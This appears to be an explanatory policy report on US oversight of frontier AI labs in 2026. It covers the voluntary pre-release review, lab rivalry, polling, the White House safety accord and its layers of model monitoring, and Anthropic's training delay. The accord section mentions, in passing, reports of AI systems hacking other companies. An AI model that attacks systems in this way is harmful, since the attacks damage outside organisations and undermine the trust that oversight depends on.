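OpenAI was the first lab known to hold back a release after the order, when it restricted the launch of GPT-5.6. Officials had not yet finished designing the voluntary process, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). They cleared a general release on 8 July, 12 days after the limited one. Tech Policy Press points out that the case left basic rules undefined, including when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out.

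Officials completed the framework in early August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). An NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to every AI model but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Other companies were eager to become trusted partners because they would get the best models early. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes how poorly outsiders understood the programme. The public therefore can't tell how many labs have used the 30-day window, or whether any has refused.

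Critics on the left and right agree that the process is voluntary only in name. The Center for American Progress thinks the June export order worked as a threat to every other lab. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the approvals "almost vibes-based" in comments to Politico that PYMNTS reprinted, and blamed officials for failing to hire experts in advance.

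The administration also has a reasonable case. A short review gives hospitals, banks and utilities time to fix their software before attackers can use a new model to find its flaws. The test may need to stay classified, since publishing it could help developers train models to pass. That risk doesn't explain why officials also kept the deadlines and the rules for choosing partners secret.

The order doesn't penalize companies for declining to take part. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that decline may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. A lab that wants either could have a commercial reason to take part, even without the threat of an export order.

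### Rivals as a reason to join or to hold back

The length of the review matters because the labs are close together. If a lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a 90-day wait could use up the whole lead, a 30-day wait a third of it and a 14-day wait about a sixth. The lab loses less if the review overlaps with its own testing, and it keeps its lead if every rival waits equally long.

A lab therefore has a reason to want its competitors in the scheme. By late June the White House was publicly pressing Meta to submit its models because OpenAI, Google and others already did, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Rivalry can help a government secure cooperation, since a company that stays out looks less responsible than its competitors. It can also let a government turn to another company when one refuses, as when OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon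 within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

Amodei (2026) thinks rivalry can also spread good practice without a government. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes how he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and reports that other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. This "Race to the Top" is plausible where researchers are scarce, as they were for Google in 2018. But the account comes from the head of the company that benefits from it, and the approach works less well for precautions that would make a lab fall behind its rivals. Nolan observes that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

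### What voters want

Polls from 2025 and 2026 show broad support for regulation, including among Republicans.

| Poll | Sample and date | Question, in brief | Result | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes | Democrats 88%, Republicans 79% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, spring 2025 | Do you trust the United States to regulate AI effectively? | 44% yes | Democrats 36%, Republicans 54% |
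| Future of Life Institute | Republican voters, published 22 May 2026 | Should the government test models for safety before release? | 79% yes | Republicans only |
| Future of Life Institute | The same | Should it have power to block models that threaten national security? | 87% yes | Republicans only |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Nationwide, 17–20 September 2026 | Are you worried that AI companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm? | 73% yes | Not given |
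| Reuters/Ipsos | The same | Would it be good to slow AI development? | 55% yes | Not given |

The Gallup result is especially useful because the question mentioned a downside. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and few people would say the government should be unable to stop a threat to national security, so the institute's figures may overstate support for a particular law. None of these questions asked about public ownership, and a voter can want the government to test models without wanting it to hold shares in the labs.

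The Pew result suggests that party affects whom people trust more than it affects whether they want rules. A few months after Trump took office, Republicans had more confidence than Democrats in American regulation, even though his administration had recently been removing regulations. The gap might reverse under a Democratic president.

Public opinion did not save the May draft. More than 60 Trump supporters, including former White House strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter that week urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release. But three businessmen who could phone the president directly had more influence on the day of the decision. Voters may have mattered more by September, with elections approaching and many communities opposing new data centres.

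### The autumn of 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of its board. The accord created no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

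The signatories interpreted the text differently. Amodei called it "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump. The text mentions possible future laws or regulations, which let both sides sign. The public event came just after the Reuters/Ipsos poll and five weeks before the midterm elections. This timing is consistent with voters pushing Trump to act, but reports of AI systems hacking other companies had also alarmed officials.

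Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump promised that it would consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), but *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) notes that he did not say what powers it would have. OpenAI and Anthropic would be discussing cooperation with the trade commission's chairman while the commission investigated their conduct.

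The Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. Early that month, according to Reuters, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported that Trump had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These remarks are compatible if "guardrails" means promises by companies and "regulation" means laws. They give little sign that the election changed his approach.

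The election result could still matter from January, when the new Congress meets. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports growing calls in Washington for restrictions on AI. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. But a party that controls a committee can demand documents without the president's signature, and the unpublished testing framework would be an obvious first request.

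### Anthropic's decision to delay training

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted to better secure its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. No law required either step, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

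The effect of the six-week pause is hard to judge from outside. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also put the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, in a passage that *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces. The delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of that lead if Anthropic did nothing useful in the meantime, but it continued smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

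Anthropic's delay shows that a lab with shareholders and close competitors can choose to slow down without being ordered to, but not that others will follow. Lifland praises the essay but argues that making the risks very small would probably require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slower development, longer than the American lead over China.

Amodei also wants a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, employee-like access for evaluators, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. His motive could be sincere concern, a desire to place the same burdens on rivals, or both. A lab that has already slowed down has more to gain from a rule that slows everyone than a lab that hasn't.

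### How fragile voluntary cooperation is

Critics often argue that voluntary cooperation collapses when politics or profits change. The length of some past arrangements gives a rough test.

| Arrangement | Started | What happened next | Time before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's promise not to build AI for weapons | June 2018 | Google dropped it in February 2025 | 6 years 8 months |
| Biden's compulsory reporting of test results | October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | 15 months |
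| OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing agreements with the Commerce Department | August 2024 | More labs joined in May 2026 | 21 months |
| Pentagon's acceptance of Anthropic's limits on use | 2024 | Officials demanded "all lawful uses" and then excluded the company | About 2 years |

The compulsory arrangement was the shortest-lived. It rested on an executive order, which the next president could revoke with a signature. Both voluntary and compulsory arrangements are fragile when one party can act alone. Google could withdraw its promise, Trump could revoke Biden's order, and the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms without anyone else's agreement. A statute is harder to undo because both chambers of Congress normally have to agree to repeal it. Firms in China, where the government abruptly cracked down on technology companies in 2020, had even less protection from a change of policy.

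Voluntary arrangements are more likely to break down when keeping them becomes expensive. Google gave up a small contract in 2018 and returned to such work when much larger contracts were available. The September 2026 accord has not yet faced such a test, which would come if one signatory had to hold back a model while another released a better one. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of each company deciding for itself.

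Fear of another export order may also make the labs' cooperation look more durable than it is. If a court rejected the legal theory behind the June order, some labs might give officials less access. Others might keep cooperating because they want contracts, help with security or a say in future rules.

Most claims about motive in these episodes rest on press reports, and many of the people quoted had a stake in the result. Trump said the May draft threatened the US lead over China, while reporters emphasised the telephone calls, and both explanations could be true. Google never published how it weighed its employees' letter against the value of the contract. The dates and terms are much better established than the reasons. The episodes involve only two presidents and a handful of labs, so they cannot show how much each of the five conditions contributed. The conditions are especially hard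 to separate in the summer of 2026, when the hacking incidents, the staff letter and the pressure from officials came within weeks of each other.
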